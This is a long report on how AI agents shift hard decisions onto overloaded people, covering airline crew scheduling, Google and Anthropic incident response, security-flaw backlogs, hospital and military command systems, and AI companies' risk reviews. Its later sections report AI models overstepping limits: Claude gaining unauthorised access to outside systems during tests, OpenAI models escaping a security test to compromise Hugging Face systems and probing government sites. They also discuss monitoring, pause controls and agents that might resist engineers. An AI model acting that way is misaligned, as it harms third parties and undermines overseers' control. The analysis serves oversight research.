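Crew assignments are especially difficult for people to take back from software because each one affects the others. When an airline cancels a flight, the pilots and flight attendants are in the wrong city for their next one. By the time a scheduler finds another crew, that crew may be close to the legal limit on its working hours. Ten crews can be matched to ten flights in more than 3.6 million ways. Adding schedulers helps less than it would at a help desk, because two of them may try to use the same crew. Southwest's staff also had poor information, since crews spent hours on hold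 trying to report where they were.

The airline recovered after flying only about a third of its schedule for several days, which gave staff time to move crews and aircraft into place. The cut reduced the number of decisions to a level people could keep up with, but it hurt the passengers whose flights were cancelled.

In December 2023, the US Department of Transportation imposed a $140 million penalty on Southwest for breaking consumer protection law by giving stranded passengers too little help and paying refunds too slowly. Southwest settled, though it disputed many of the findings (Fortune, 2023). Transportation Secretary Pete Buttigieg told NPR, in an interview published by WPR, that the penalty was a signal to the whole industry not to cut corners.

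The penalty therefore doesn't establish why the crew system failed. Watterson's explanation is credible, but an executive may find it easier to blame software than a schedule with too little slack. Both the software and the schedule could have contributed. Software that handles ordinary disruption well makes a tight schedule possible, which leaves people with more to repair when the software fails.

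Southwest has since upgraded the software to cope with large numbers of late cancellations. Delta had a similar problem in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its crew-tracking software couldn't process so many changes. An AI agent from late 2026 might work out new assignments much faster than either airline's software did. But it would still need the crews' locations, which Southwest often couldn't find out in 2022 until a pilot got through on the phone.

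## Evidence from operations centres

Southwest's crew schedulers worked in an operations centre, where a small team watches a large system and acts when something goes wrong. Hospitals and security companies run such centres too. In software companies the team may be a few engineers with pagers, who can be asleep at home when the system fails. AI agents now do much of the watching, and they have shortened outages and reduced how often some engineers are woken at night. But in security, AI finds software flaws much faster than people can fix them, and the people who decide what to do about each flaw are busier than before.

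### AI agents that repair outages

When an online service fails, the engineer on call has to work out what broke, limit the damage and check that the remedy worked. Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, in *AI in SRE*, describe how Google has given parts of this job to AI. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping such services running.)

When an alert arrives, an agent called AI Operator investigates several possible causes in parallel and picks a remedy, such as moving traffic away from a faulty group of servers. It applies the remedy itself if the incident is minor, but needs an engineer's approval for critical operations. If the alert doesn't clear afterwards, it investigates again. If it can't find the cause, it calls an engineer and posts a record of what it has tried. A separate program checks each action in advance, and engineers can press a "red button"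 that pauses every agent at once.

Google has run AI Operator on thousands of incidents, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't report how many it resolved on its own, the figure that would best show how much it relieves people. They report that, in a controlled comparison, giving engineers an AI-written hypothesis about the cause cut the average time to bring an incident under control by 10%. Dashboards that gather the evidence for each incident cut that time by roughly 44%, though only for the incidents they support, which may be the more familiar ones.

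Google wants to hold the cost of operations steady while its programmers produce up to four times as many code changes, which is close to planning for what the law of stretched systems predicts. Suppose incidents rise in proportion to changes, and engineers spend 44% less time on each one. Engineers would then spend 4 × 0.56 = 2.24 times as long on incidents as before. To keep that time at its current level, agents would have to resolve about 55% of incidents alone, or 72% if engineers saved only 10% of their time on each one. The fourfold increase is a target, but in Google's podcast episode *Matt Zelesko and the Future of SRE*, Zelesko says that the pace of change to live systems is already "increasing dramatically".

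More changes can also turn a routine decision into a hard one. The standard response to a bad update is to restore the last version that worked. If dozens of other changes have gone out since then, restoring it may also remove a security fix, and someone has to weigh that risk against the risk of leaving the bad update in place, during an outage. Google plans to rely more on switches that turn off individual features, and on AI that writes repairs quickly enough to make restoring an old version unnecessary.

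### Where Claude helped and where it misled

In his March 2026 talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Alex Palcuie answers no. He is an engineer at Anthropic whose job is to keep Claude running, and he uses Claude to investigate its outages.

On New Year's Eve, requests to one of Anthropic's models began to fail. Claude found that each failing request it examined had exactly 22 images attached, and that about 200 accounts were sending such requests. It then found that these accounts belonged to a group of roughly 4,000 created with the same email template, most of which had not yet sent any requests. Claude told Palcuie to stop looking at the errors because this was fraud. Without Claude, he would have logged an ordinary bug and not alerted the fraud team. Claude therefore gave people a decision they would otherwise have missed, but it may also have spared them a worse one later, with all 4,000 accounts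 active.

Claude was much less reliable at telling a cause from a symptom. Anthropic's servers store intermediate results so that they don't have to reprocess a whole conversation for each new word. When they lose these results, they have to recompute them, and the graphs show requests doubling just as errors appear. Claude repeatedly concluded that demand had risen and that Anthropic needed more servers. Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. He could do so because he had seen the same failure before, but he thinks a new colleague would have believed Claude.

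Palcuie worries that engineers who merely approve Claude's repairs will learn little from them and will be unprepared for an outage that Claude can't fix. Google, by contrast, considers it "counterproductive" to preserve manual skills that can't keep up with the scale of its systems, and wants engineers to design the agents' limits instead. But AI Operator still hands those engineers the incidents it can't explain, an arrangement that troubled Bainbridge.

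The best example of an agent relieving people of this burden involves a less critical system. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an agent that responds first when the company's system for building and testing code fails. It judges whether an alert can wait until morning, and posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. Sachin Malhotra, the engineer who built it, recalls a colleague telling him at 10 p.m. that about 44 tests had stopped running. Investigating this would once have taken him an hour. Claude traced the problem to a setting that someone had turned on that morning, and Malhotra only had to ask the colleague to turn it off.

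Malhotra reports that Claude has absorbed the after-hours disruptions, even though Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. He spends the time this frees on making the system more reliable, which should mean fewer incidents later. If his experience is typical, it counts against the pessimistic argument, because the person on call got relief even as the volume of work rose. However, Anthropic sells Claude and doesn't report how many night calls there were before and after Claude took over this work. Also, a failed test delays a programmer, whereas the outages Palcuie handles cut off customers.

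### Coordination and strange failures

Lorin Hochstein has long doubted that better tools will make outages go away. In *Why this stuff is hard*, a set of slides from 2023, when he worked at Netflix, he listed the law of stretched systems among the reasons software companies will never stop having outages.

*Lots of AI SRE, no AI incident management* (2026), a post on Surfing Complexity, argues that vendors have automated diagnosis and neglected coordination. In a serious outage, each engineer understands only part of the system. The team that runs a database can see that a new kind of query is overloading it, but only the team whose program sends those queries knows why they started. Someone has to bring these people together, keep track of who is testing which idea, and notice when a colleague is stuck. An agent can summarise the situation for a newcomer, but its summary soon goes out of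 date.

Hochstein also thinks that any single agent will sometimes fixate on a wrong explanation, as people do, so difficult outages will always need several responders and someone to coordinate them. Claude's repeated mistake about the servers is consistent with this. Coordination will therefore remain necessary, but people may not have to do it. AI Operator already sends sub-agents to pursue separate questions, and by the time Hochstein wrote, at least one startup was trying to automate the coordination as well.

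J. Paul Reed's account in *The Ironies of A^2 I^2* shows how AI can get in the way of coordination. Reed, who coordinates incident response at the financial company Chime, describes a team that was moving a service from the programming language Java to Go. The new version mishandled some data, its author had left, and hardly anyone on the team knew Go, so they asked an AI tool to translate the missing piece. The result caused a second incident and days of cleanup, and Reed estimates that it made the original incident two to three times as long. He thinks the person in charge would have found a Go programmer if the team had mentioned that it was relying on AI.

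Reed collected such stories from other engineers and admits that he can't prove how long the incident would otherwise have lasted. The tools involved are more than a year old. To support the stories, he cites an experiment by Woods and colleagues in which nurses did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI, but 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. On these figures, a tool that misleads nurses a third of the time could leave them slightly worse off overall. This risk matters most in unusual incidents, where the tool is most likely to be wrong.

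In Surfing Complexity's *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein considers the opposing view of Boris Tane, who wants agents to take every alert first and call a person only when they meet something new. Tane has founded a company on this idea. Hochstein expects it to work for many incidents, but he fears that an agent will one day fail to recognise that it can't handle an incident, and will make several bad repairs before anyone steps in. The engineers would then have to deal with a fault that was too complicated for the agent as well as the agent's changes, and might have to fight the agent for control.

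This is a forecast, and Google's red button and its record of each agent's actions address part of the problem. Still, Hochstein has identified a problem that average recovery times would hide. If agents shorten 99 outages by half an hour each but lengthen the hundredth by 40 hours, total outage time falls by 9.5 hours. The average improves, but the people on call for the hundredth outage bear a much heavier burden.

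### Flaws found faster than people can fix them

By mid-November 2026, the organisations that assign ID numbers to security flaws had recorded more than 100,000 new ones since January, over twice the total for 2025. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck believes researchers found most of them with the help of AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so twice as many flaws means about 1,400 exploited flaws instead of 700.

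Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives security researchers access to its strongest models, shows where the work piles up. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports VulnCheck's count of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger on 2 November:

| Status in the ledger | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
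| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Total | 7,349 |

Most of Anthropic's 37,966 findings had yet to reach maintainers, the people who look after programs, often as volunteers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the total had grown by 11,813 in eight weeks, while the number marked fixed had grown by 15.

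The comparison is too harsh. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, notes that Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 patched flaws, of which the ledger marks only 217 as fixed. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, gives the dashboard's early September figure as 421, so maintainers patched about 208 flaws in those eight weeks. Many of the reports were also too recent for anyone to have dealt with them. VulnCheck sells data on security flaws and advertises its products below its analysis. Even so, 208 patches are few compared with nearly 12,000 new findings.

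The slowest step is checking whether a finding is real. In October, Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported more than 29,000 candidate flaws, of which people had reviewed about 6,000, and described the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity". Anthropic then offered maintainers a scanner whose results they could check themselves, and sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to those who had asked for everything. The maintainers agreed to this, but it still relocated the burden, because Anthropic's queue got shorter when other people took over the checking.

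### Which flaws to fix, and how fast

Garrity lists questions a maintainer has to answer about each report, such as whether the flaw is more than an ordinary bug, whether an attacker could reach the faulty code, and whether someone has already reported it. Claude's severity ratings are a poor guide to which report to read first. Among flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

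The maintainers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for security reports in January. The reports then improved, but the maintainers' workload grew. Willison (2026) quotes cURL's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, who by May was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and found their quality "way higher than ever before". A maintainer can dismiss a silly report in a minute but may need hours to check a long, credible one. Stenberg wrote that his wife had voiced concern about his working hours for the first time.

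Many of the credible reports are still rejected. Of 34 that Anthropic had sent to cURL, the maintainers rejected 19, confirmed six as minor and had nine left to assess. In late October they began requiring reports of low and medium severity to be submitted publicly. They made this one uncomfortable policy decision to avoid handling every minor report in secret. Outsiders can now help check these reports, but attackers can read them too.

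Speed is a separate decision. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, explains that cURL brought its October release forward by a few weeks because of one serious flaw. Every organisation that uses the program then had to choose between installing the new version at once and testing it first. Testing gives attackers more time, but it lowers the risk that the fix itself causes an outage. It is worth the delay if:

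(f₁ − f₂) × O > p × A

Here f₁ is the chance that an untested fix causes an outage, f₂ the chance that a tested one does, O the cost of an outage, p the chance of an attack during the delay and A the cost of that attack. Suppose testing lowers the chance of an outage from 2% to 0.5%, an outage costs $200,000 and an attack costs $1 million. Testing then saves $3,000 on average, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of an attack during the delay is below 0.3%. Nobody knows that chance for a new flaw, and Loupia reports that attackers are also getting faster.

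The number of fixes adds to the risk. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). If each fix had a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking something, a company that installed 60 of them would have a 6% chance of at least one breakage, while a company that installed 1,200 would have a 70% chance.

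That month Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and two US government agencies all had outages. *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports former security officials' warning that pressure to fix flaws quickly makes downtime more likely. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) links some of the outages to hurried fixes. The US government saw no sign that the outages were connected, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). Both could be true, since many companies hurrying for the same reason could fail separately. But the evidence that hurried fixes caused outages is mainly expert opinion about a few weeks. A count of outages from faulty fixes over several years would be much better evidence.

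AI could relieve maintainers by writing security fixes. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested two leading models of mid-2026 on six serious and complicated flaws. The models seldom removed a flaw completely without changing the program's behaviour, and some fixes passed the tests but left the cause in place. This was a small set of difficult flaws, and newer models have come out since. An expert would still have to review each fix, which would save time only if most of the fixes were good.

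Large companies seem to be coping better than volunteers. *L'IA débusque deux fois plus de failles de sécurité que l'an dernier* (Olivier, 2026) reports that Oracle fixed 1,449 flaws in July 2026, compared with 309 a year earlier. Anthropic wrote in May that a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of fixes. Small projects can keep up too if someone else checks the flaws first. Cornelißen runs a modest AI search that verifies each flaw before reporting it to a maintainer. It has reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, which have fixed 80% of them.

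### Sorting security alerts

In a security operations centre, analysts watch an organisation's computers for signs of an attack. Most alerts are false alarms, and recognising them looks like a good job for software.

*Automated Alert Classification and Triage* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes triage software trained on analysts' past decisions and used in a working centre. Over six months, the software cut the number of alerts that analysts saw by 61%, with a false negative rate of 1.36%. At that rate, a centre with ten genuine alerts a day would miss about one a week. Tired analysts also miss some genuine alerts, so the software may not have made the centre less safe.

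Bono, Grana and Xu (2024) of Microsoft found that organisations resolved security incidents about 30% faster after adopting the company's generative AI tool. They warn that the tool may not have caused the improvement, since organisations that buy it may also be improving in other ways. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) examined 3,090 questions that 45 analysts asked a language model over ten months. The analysts mostly wanted help interpreting technical data or wording reports. They rarely asked the model to decide whether something was an attack, so they seem to keep the final judgment for themselves. Using the model this way saves time on each hard decision but does not reduce the number of hard decisions analysts have to make.

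### A hospital command centre in Bradford

Bradford Royal Infirmary in northern England opened a command centre in 2019. Staff who manage beds and patient transfers sit together in front of screens that show how full each department is and which patients are waiting. The software is meant to warn them before the hospital fills up, so they can move patients while beds are still free.

*Effect of a hospital command centre on patient safety* (Mebrahtu and colleagues, 2023) compared Bradford with a similar hospital that had no command centre, using records from January 2018 to August 2021. Deaths fell slightly at Bradford as the programme went on, but fell by about as much at the other hospital. When the researchers looked at the software alone, without the training and reorganisation that came with it, they found no effect on any of their safety measures.

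The results for patient flow, which the same team published separately, were mixed. Emergency patients saw a clinician up to about ten minutes sooner after arriving, but the time from treatment to the end of the consultation grew by about 50 minutes in the later stages. Length of stay did not change significantly. The delay may have moved from before patients saw a clinician to after they were treated, but the pandemic began a few months after the centre opened and disrupted every emergency department in the country. More than 40% of treatment times were also missing from the records.

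Neither paper counted the decisions that the bed managers made. Seeing the whole hospital at once could make each decision easier, or it could show the managers many more problems that they now feel obliged to solve. Somebody still has to choose which patient to move when no bed is free. Bradford's experience is at least a warning against assuming that better information creates spare capacity.

### Call centres after chatbots

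Call centres have lost jobs since chatbots spread. In October 2026, the workforce data company Revelio Labs reported that global call-centre employment had fallen 5.3% from its December 2023 peak, which followed more than a decade of growth. The decline began in rich countries. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who moved on took other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

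A 5.3% fall in the number of workers would add little to the burden on those who remain. If the number of hard calls had stayed the same and chatbots settled none of them, each remaining worker would take 5.6% more hard calls. Chatbots would only have to settle about one hard call in 19 to cancel that increase. However, some centres will have cut far more than the worldwide average, and Revelio's figures measure the number of workers, not calls.

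There is little evidence that the calls left to human workers are longer or more distressing. Managers often report that the average call has become longer, but that would happen if chatbots just took the short ones. The Taobao trial provides better evidence because it compared similar conversations, and chats ran longer when a worker took over from the agent. No comparable study has tracked call-centre workers' distress before and after a chatbot was introduced.

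Companies' own reports give mixed evidence. The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was handling two thirds of customer chats and that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%. If the assistant had only postponed problems, repeat enquiries should have risen. Klarna later began hiring people again, after its chief executive conceded that cutting costs had lowered the quality of service.

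In 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia said a voice bot had reduced its calls by 2,000 a week, and moved to cut 45 jobs. The union replied that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. The bank reversed the cuts and apologised, admitting it had not properly considered whether it still needed the jobs. During the dispute, the people who normally dealt with the most difficult complaints were also taking ordinary calls.

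## How overloaded decision-makers could contribute to a catastrophe

Overload would be far more dangerous among people who approve air strikes, keep shared computer systems running or decide whether a powerful AI model is safe to release than in a bank's call centre, where it leads to longer waits and some mishandled complaints. Most of the steps that could lead from overload to a catastrophe (harm on a national scale or larger) have already happened somewhere, but separately and with much smaller consequences. Nobody has yet traced a catastrophe to the whole sequence.

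### From workplace strain to large-scale harm

The path begins when agents speed up work and connect systems that used to run separately. Organisations then use their staff's spare time to produce more. Later, an unexpected problem affects many places at once, and the few people able to judge it face more urgent decisions than they can make. They respond late or approve whatever the software proposes, and the harm spreads.

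| Step | Observed so far | Still an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Tempo rises and systems become connected | Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code as in 2021–2025 | Agents will connect systems that a whole country depends on |
| Spare capacity disappears | Full hospitals and overworked cURL maintainers | Most organisations that use agents will end up like this |
| One surprise hits many places | San Francisco's power cut and several cloud outages | A failure among AI agents would spread as widely |
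| The people who can judge it are saturated | Southwest's crew schedulers | The same would happen to people guarding against the worst harms |
| Delay or reflexive approval lets harm spread | A delayed ambulance, and testers who let through 86% of dangerous commands | The harm would grow into a catastrophe |

How much a delay matters depends on how fast the harm grows. Suppose the number of systems affected by an agent's error doubles every 30 minutes. In the queue calculation, when 32 items arrived each day, the lone reviewer took an average of 48 minutes to get to a new one. In that time, the number of affected systems would triple. At 38 items a day, the average wait was 3 hours 48 minutes, long enough for the number to grow nearly 200 times as large.

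An error stops spreading once there are no more systems for it to affect, and a real team would move an urgent item to the front of the queue. But somebody first has to recognise that the item is urgent, which is hard when the other 37 look much the same.

### How one failure reaches many organisations

On 20 October 2025, a failure at Amazon Web Services, which rents computing to other companies, disrupted online services around the world. Microsoft's Azure and the internet company Cloudflare had widespread outages within about a month. Woods treats the Amazon outage as a benchmark for a new kind of risk, in which a breakdown in one layer of a single company's systems deprives many seemingly unrelated organisations of critical services.

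According to Amazon, two copies of a program that updates internet address records interfered with each other and left a major database service without an address. The program couldn't repair the record, so engineers had to do it by hand. They restored the database after about three hours. But by then, a system that manages Amazon's servers had so much unfinished work that it couldn't catch up, and the engineers had no established procedure for fixing it. Some services took most of the day to recover.

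This event involved ordinary automation, not an AI agent, and it caused no catastrophe. But it included several steps on the path to one, including a surprise that only a few engineers at one company could handle while thousands of its customers waited.

Backups offer less protection than they seem to when they share a hidden weakness. Woods lists this among findings from aviation: complicated automation can hide connections between systems designed as independent backups, so that they fail together. Suppose a hospital has two ways to look up patients' medication, and each fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both are down 0.01% of the time. If both also rely on a cloud service that is down 0.5% of the time, the hospital loses both about 50 times as often. Nobody may know about the connection until the cloud service fails and the staff have to decide what to give each patient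 from memory and paper.

AI agents could create more of these connections because they deal with other companies' agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework the Australian government commissioned, distinguishes three situations by who controls the agents. An insurer that runs all the agents in its claims department can change or stop any of them. If its agents trade with other companies' agents in a marketplace with shared rules, the insurer can stop only its own. On the open internet, agents meet strangers' agents, and no central authority governs them all.

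In the second and third situations in this classification, the person who understands the problem may lack the power to stop it, however much time they have. Ten companies might each see a small oddity in their own agents' behaviour, while only someone who could see all ten would recognise a crisis. Reid and colleagues are also concerned that oversight could become overloaded before people can intervene. Their selection of possible failures is useful for helping organisations plan, but it doesn't establish how likely any of them is.

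### Military targeting

The US military's Maven Smart System gathers data from satellites and other sensors, highlights possible targets, and passes a proposed strike up the chain of command for approval. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system through a series of exercises. With about 20 people, the corps matched the performance of an Iraq War targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff and was reputed to be the most efficient in US military history.

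The apparent hundredfold concentration of decisions rests on a loose comparison. The corps was practising, while the earlier cell was fighting a war. At least 21 companies helped build and update the software, and their staff aren't counted in the 20. The total number of people working on targeting may not have fallen either. Using a growth rate claimed by Palantir, the company that integrates the software, CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* estimates that Maven had about 80,000 users by 2026, up from 20,000 in May 2025.

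Army leaders hope that firing units will eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose and which to dismiss. If all 20 people in a cell did nothing but decide, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. If only four had the authority to decide, each would have about 14 seconds. Many of the decisions might be easy, such as dismissing a tractor that the software has mistaken for a tank. But Army leaders want to use the time saved to make more decisions, much as Gulf War commanders did with equipment meant to ease their operators' work.

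When the United States attacked Iran in 2026, its forces hit over 1,000 targets on the first day, in an attack almost twice as large as the opening attack on Iraq in 2003. The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* (2026) credits AI systems, chiefly Maven, with making this possible. The average of one target every 86 seconds doesn't measure how long anyone spent on a decision, because many officers work in parallel and planners can choose targets for an opening attack weeks or months ahead.

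There is little public evidence on how long people spend on each target or how often they choose wrongly. Probasco left out the details of Maven's use because the system is still in service. In tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for analysts working with the corps. Newer versions may well do better. These figures also measure only object recognition, which is the first step in deciding whether a strike is lawful and worth the risk to civilians. A person who has time to check the software's suggestions can catch many of its mistakes.

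Soldiers told Probasco's team that they had noticed an algorithm performing worse as the weather changed, and had worked with its developers to improve it. The algorithm hadn't failed outright, so a team rushing through hundreds of suggestions might have missed the decline.

There is a good argument that faster analysis gives people more time for judgment. Probasco describes the manual process as inefficient and prone to error at every stage, from collecting data to getting permission to fire. Suppose an officer has 30 minutes for each target and spends 25 of them on this preparation. If software cuts the preparation to 5 minutes, the officer can spend the other 25 finding out who is in the building. What happens to that time depends on how many targets the officer then has to handle:

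| | Targets an hour | Preparation for each | Time left to judge each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the software | 2 | 25 minutes | 5 minutes |
| With the software | 2 | 5 minutes | 25 minutes |
| With the software | 4 | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| With the software | 6 | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| With the software | 10 | 5 minutes | 1 minute |

In this invented example, commanders could double the number of targets and still give the officer twice as long to judge each one. The officer would have less time per target than before only if commanders more than tripled the number. The argument for Maven therefore holds as long as commanders limit the tempo, which is easier in a planned campaign than when the enemy is shooting back. The software could record when each request arrived and when someone approved it, so it would be possible to check whether they do.

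Striking a single wrong target can kill many people, but a much larger catastrophe would probably come from escalation. If both sides use AI to strike faster, each has less time to find out whether an attack was deliberate before responding. Leaders could then respond to a mistake as if it were the start of a wider war. This is an inference from the faster pace of strikes. The published evidence about Maven covers how many targets a force can process, not how wars spread.

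### Human review at AI companies

At AI companies, agents speed up the research that people have to judge. OpenAI estimated that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents completed doubled between March and October 2026. Faster research produces more capable models sooner, and someone has to decide whether each model is safe enough to keep training, give to staff or release.

People can now read only a small fraction of what AI models do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had put it online. Anthropic found three of the incidents with an AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some transcripts,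 and Anthropic didn't discover the fourth incident, which happened in January, until August.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. A person spending five minutes on each would need 767,000 hours, or more than 400 years of full-time work. The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is reassuring, although a search that misses half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. The reviewer and the models under review were also all Claude models, so they may share blind spots.

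Outside experts have had trouble keeping up too. In a 186-page risk report published in August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) from "very low" to "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's best tests of research ability had become too easy to be informative, and that a gap in one of its safety filters had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

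Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI risks, call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight" because they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of safeguards or training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Limited capability is an uncomfortable reason for reassurance because the models keep becoming more capable.

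A second review shows how late a judgment can come. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It published this view on 5 November, nearly four months later. A warning that late may still be useful, but it leaves much less time to act.

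More reviewers would help only up to a point. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A model may do well on a safety test because training taught it to pass the test. METR had extensive access to private data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), yet both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine the evidence. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, which makes it difficult for others to help judge it.

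Few people outside the companies do this work. In *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, 春夏冬 (2026) reports that Anthropic began giving six METR staff almost the same access as its own risk team in October. METR was also one of four outside organisations that OpenAI invited in November to assess its models and safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. If both companies had an emergency in the same week, they would compete for some of the same experts.

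OpenAI has twice slowed its own work by pausing training. In August, it paused some training for two weeks after its models broke out of a security test and compromised systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also increased its use of AI models to monitor other models, which adds an average of 20% to the computing needed for parts of training. OpenAI paused training again in late September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links this pause to other incidents in which OpenAI's agents behaved unexpectedly on government websites.

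OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the rules that followed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a model must pass one review before staff can use it and another before release. OpenAI acknowledges that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. This counts against the pessimistic path, because a company under heavy competitive pressure gave up speed to allow more time for judgment. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

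OpenAI can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but a person or a monitor must first notice that something is wrong, and Anthropic's January incident took seven months to come to light. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It says OpenAI is still working towards a full safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation.

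Human review has therefore lagged behind the models at least some of the time at both companies. To judge whether the new reviews will keep up, outsiders would need to know how many people carry them out, how long each one takes, and how often they delay or stop a model.

### How agents could prevent a catastrophe

Agents can prevent a catastrophe as well as hasten one. In the example of an error whose reach doubles every 30 minutes, an agent that detects it two hours earlier cuts the number of affected systems by a factor of 16. Agents already investigate outages at Google while the engineers are asleep, and only software could have searched Anthropic's 481 million transcripts. Agents may also prevent some of the human errors that start disasters, as Waymo's lower crash rate suggests.

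OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* makes this case for computer security, arguing that AI can help defenders find and fix flaws, detect intruders and respond to attacks on a scale that used to be impossible. It calls the present a "defender's window", a possibly temporary period in which defenders have the advantage. OpenAI sells these tools, and it admits in the same document that its own models got past the controls meant to isolate them. Still, defenders have one lasting advantage, because they can scan their own software before anyone attacks it. The backlog of unfixed flaws shows that they can lose this advantage if they find flaws much faster than people can fix them.

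The two effects can also occur together. Agents that resolve small incidents without help make those incidents less likely to grow, but they may also give managers a reason to keep fewer experts on call for the rare incident that agents can't handle. Many quick repairs are easily worth one bad week in a payroll office, but no number of them would make up for the worst case in a nuclear command centre.

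The lack of a catastrophe so far is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If this path led to one catastrophe a decade on average, there would be an 82% chance of getting through two years without any, and capable agents have not been in wide use for much longer than that. Smaller failures are more informative because there are more of them. People contained the ones described here within hours or days, usually by stopping or cutting back the service. Waymo suspended its rides and Southwest flew a third of its schedule, but a power grid or an army at war can't stop so easily.

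Investigators might also miss the role of overload in a catastrophe. They would find that someone had approved something they should have refused, and could record the cause as human error, as the commission on Three Mile Island largely did. To show that overload contributed, they would need to know how many other decisions that person faced in the same hour and whether colleagues with more time had caught similar mistakes.

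## What keeps freed capacity available for hard decisions

People have more time for hard decisions only if somebody keeps part of their day free. Managers can protect that time by limiting how much work each person takes on, or by slowing the agents when reviewers fall behind. They can also keep people in practice and hand cases over to them sooner. Workload limits have the best evidence, although it comes from hospital wards without AI agents. Support for the other measures comes more from reasoning about how they should work than from measured results.

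### Capacity for manoeuvre

Woods (2018), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, defines graceful extensibility as a system's ability to stretch when a surprise takes it beyond what it normally handles. Its opposite is brittleness, a sudden collapse at that limit. The theory assumes that resources are finite and conditions keep changing, so every person, team or organisation has a limited range and will eventually face something outside it. A team cannot hold enough in reserve for every surprise, so its survival also depends on neighbours, who can add to its capacity or reduce it.

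Capacity for manoeuvre is how much more a team can handle on top of everything already in progress. A saturated team has none left. Suppose five engineers work eight hours each, 40 hours in total, and their manager commits only 30 of those hours in advance, leaving 10 spare. An outage that takes 6 hours of work leaves them 4. If a second outage needs 9, they are 5 hours short and must drop planned work or borrow an engineer. If the manager had committed all 40 hours, they would have been short from the first outage.

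Hours are a rough measure of the reserve, since 10 free hours are little use if the people who are free don't understand the database. The reserve must also exist before the surprise, as Woods emphasises, because nobody can train an engineer during an outage.

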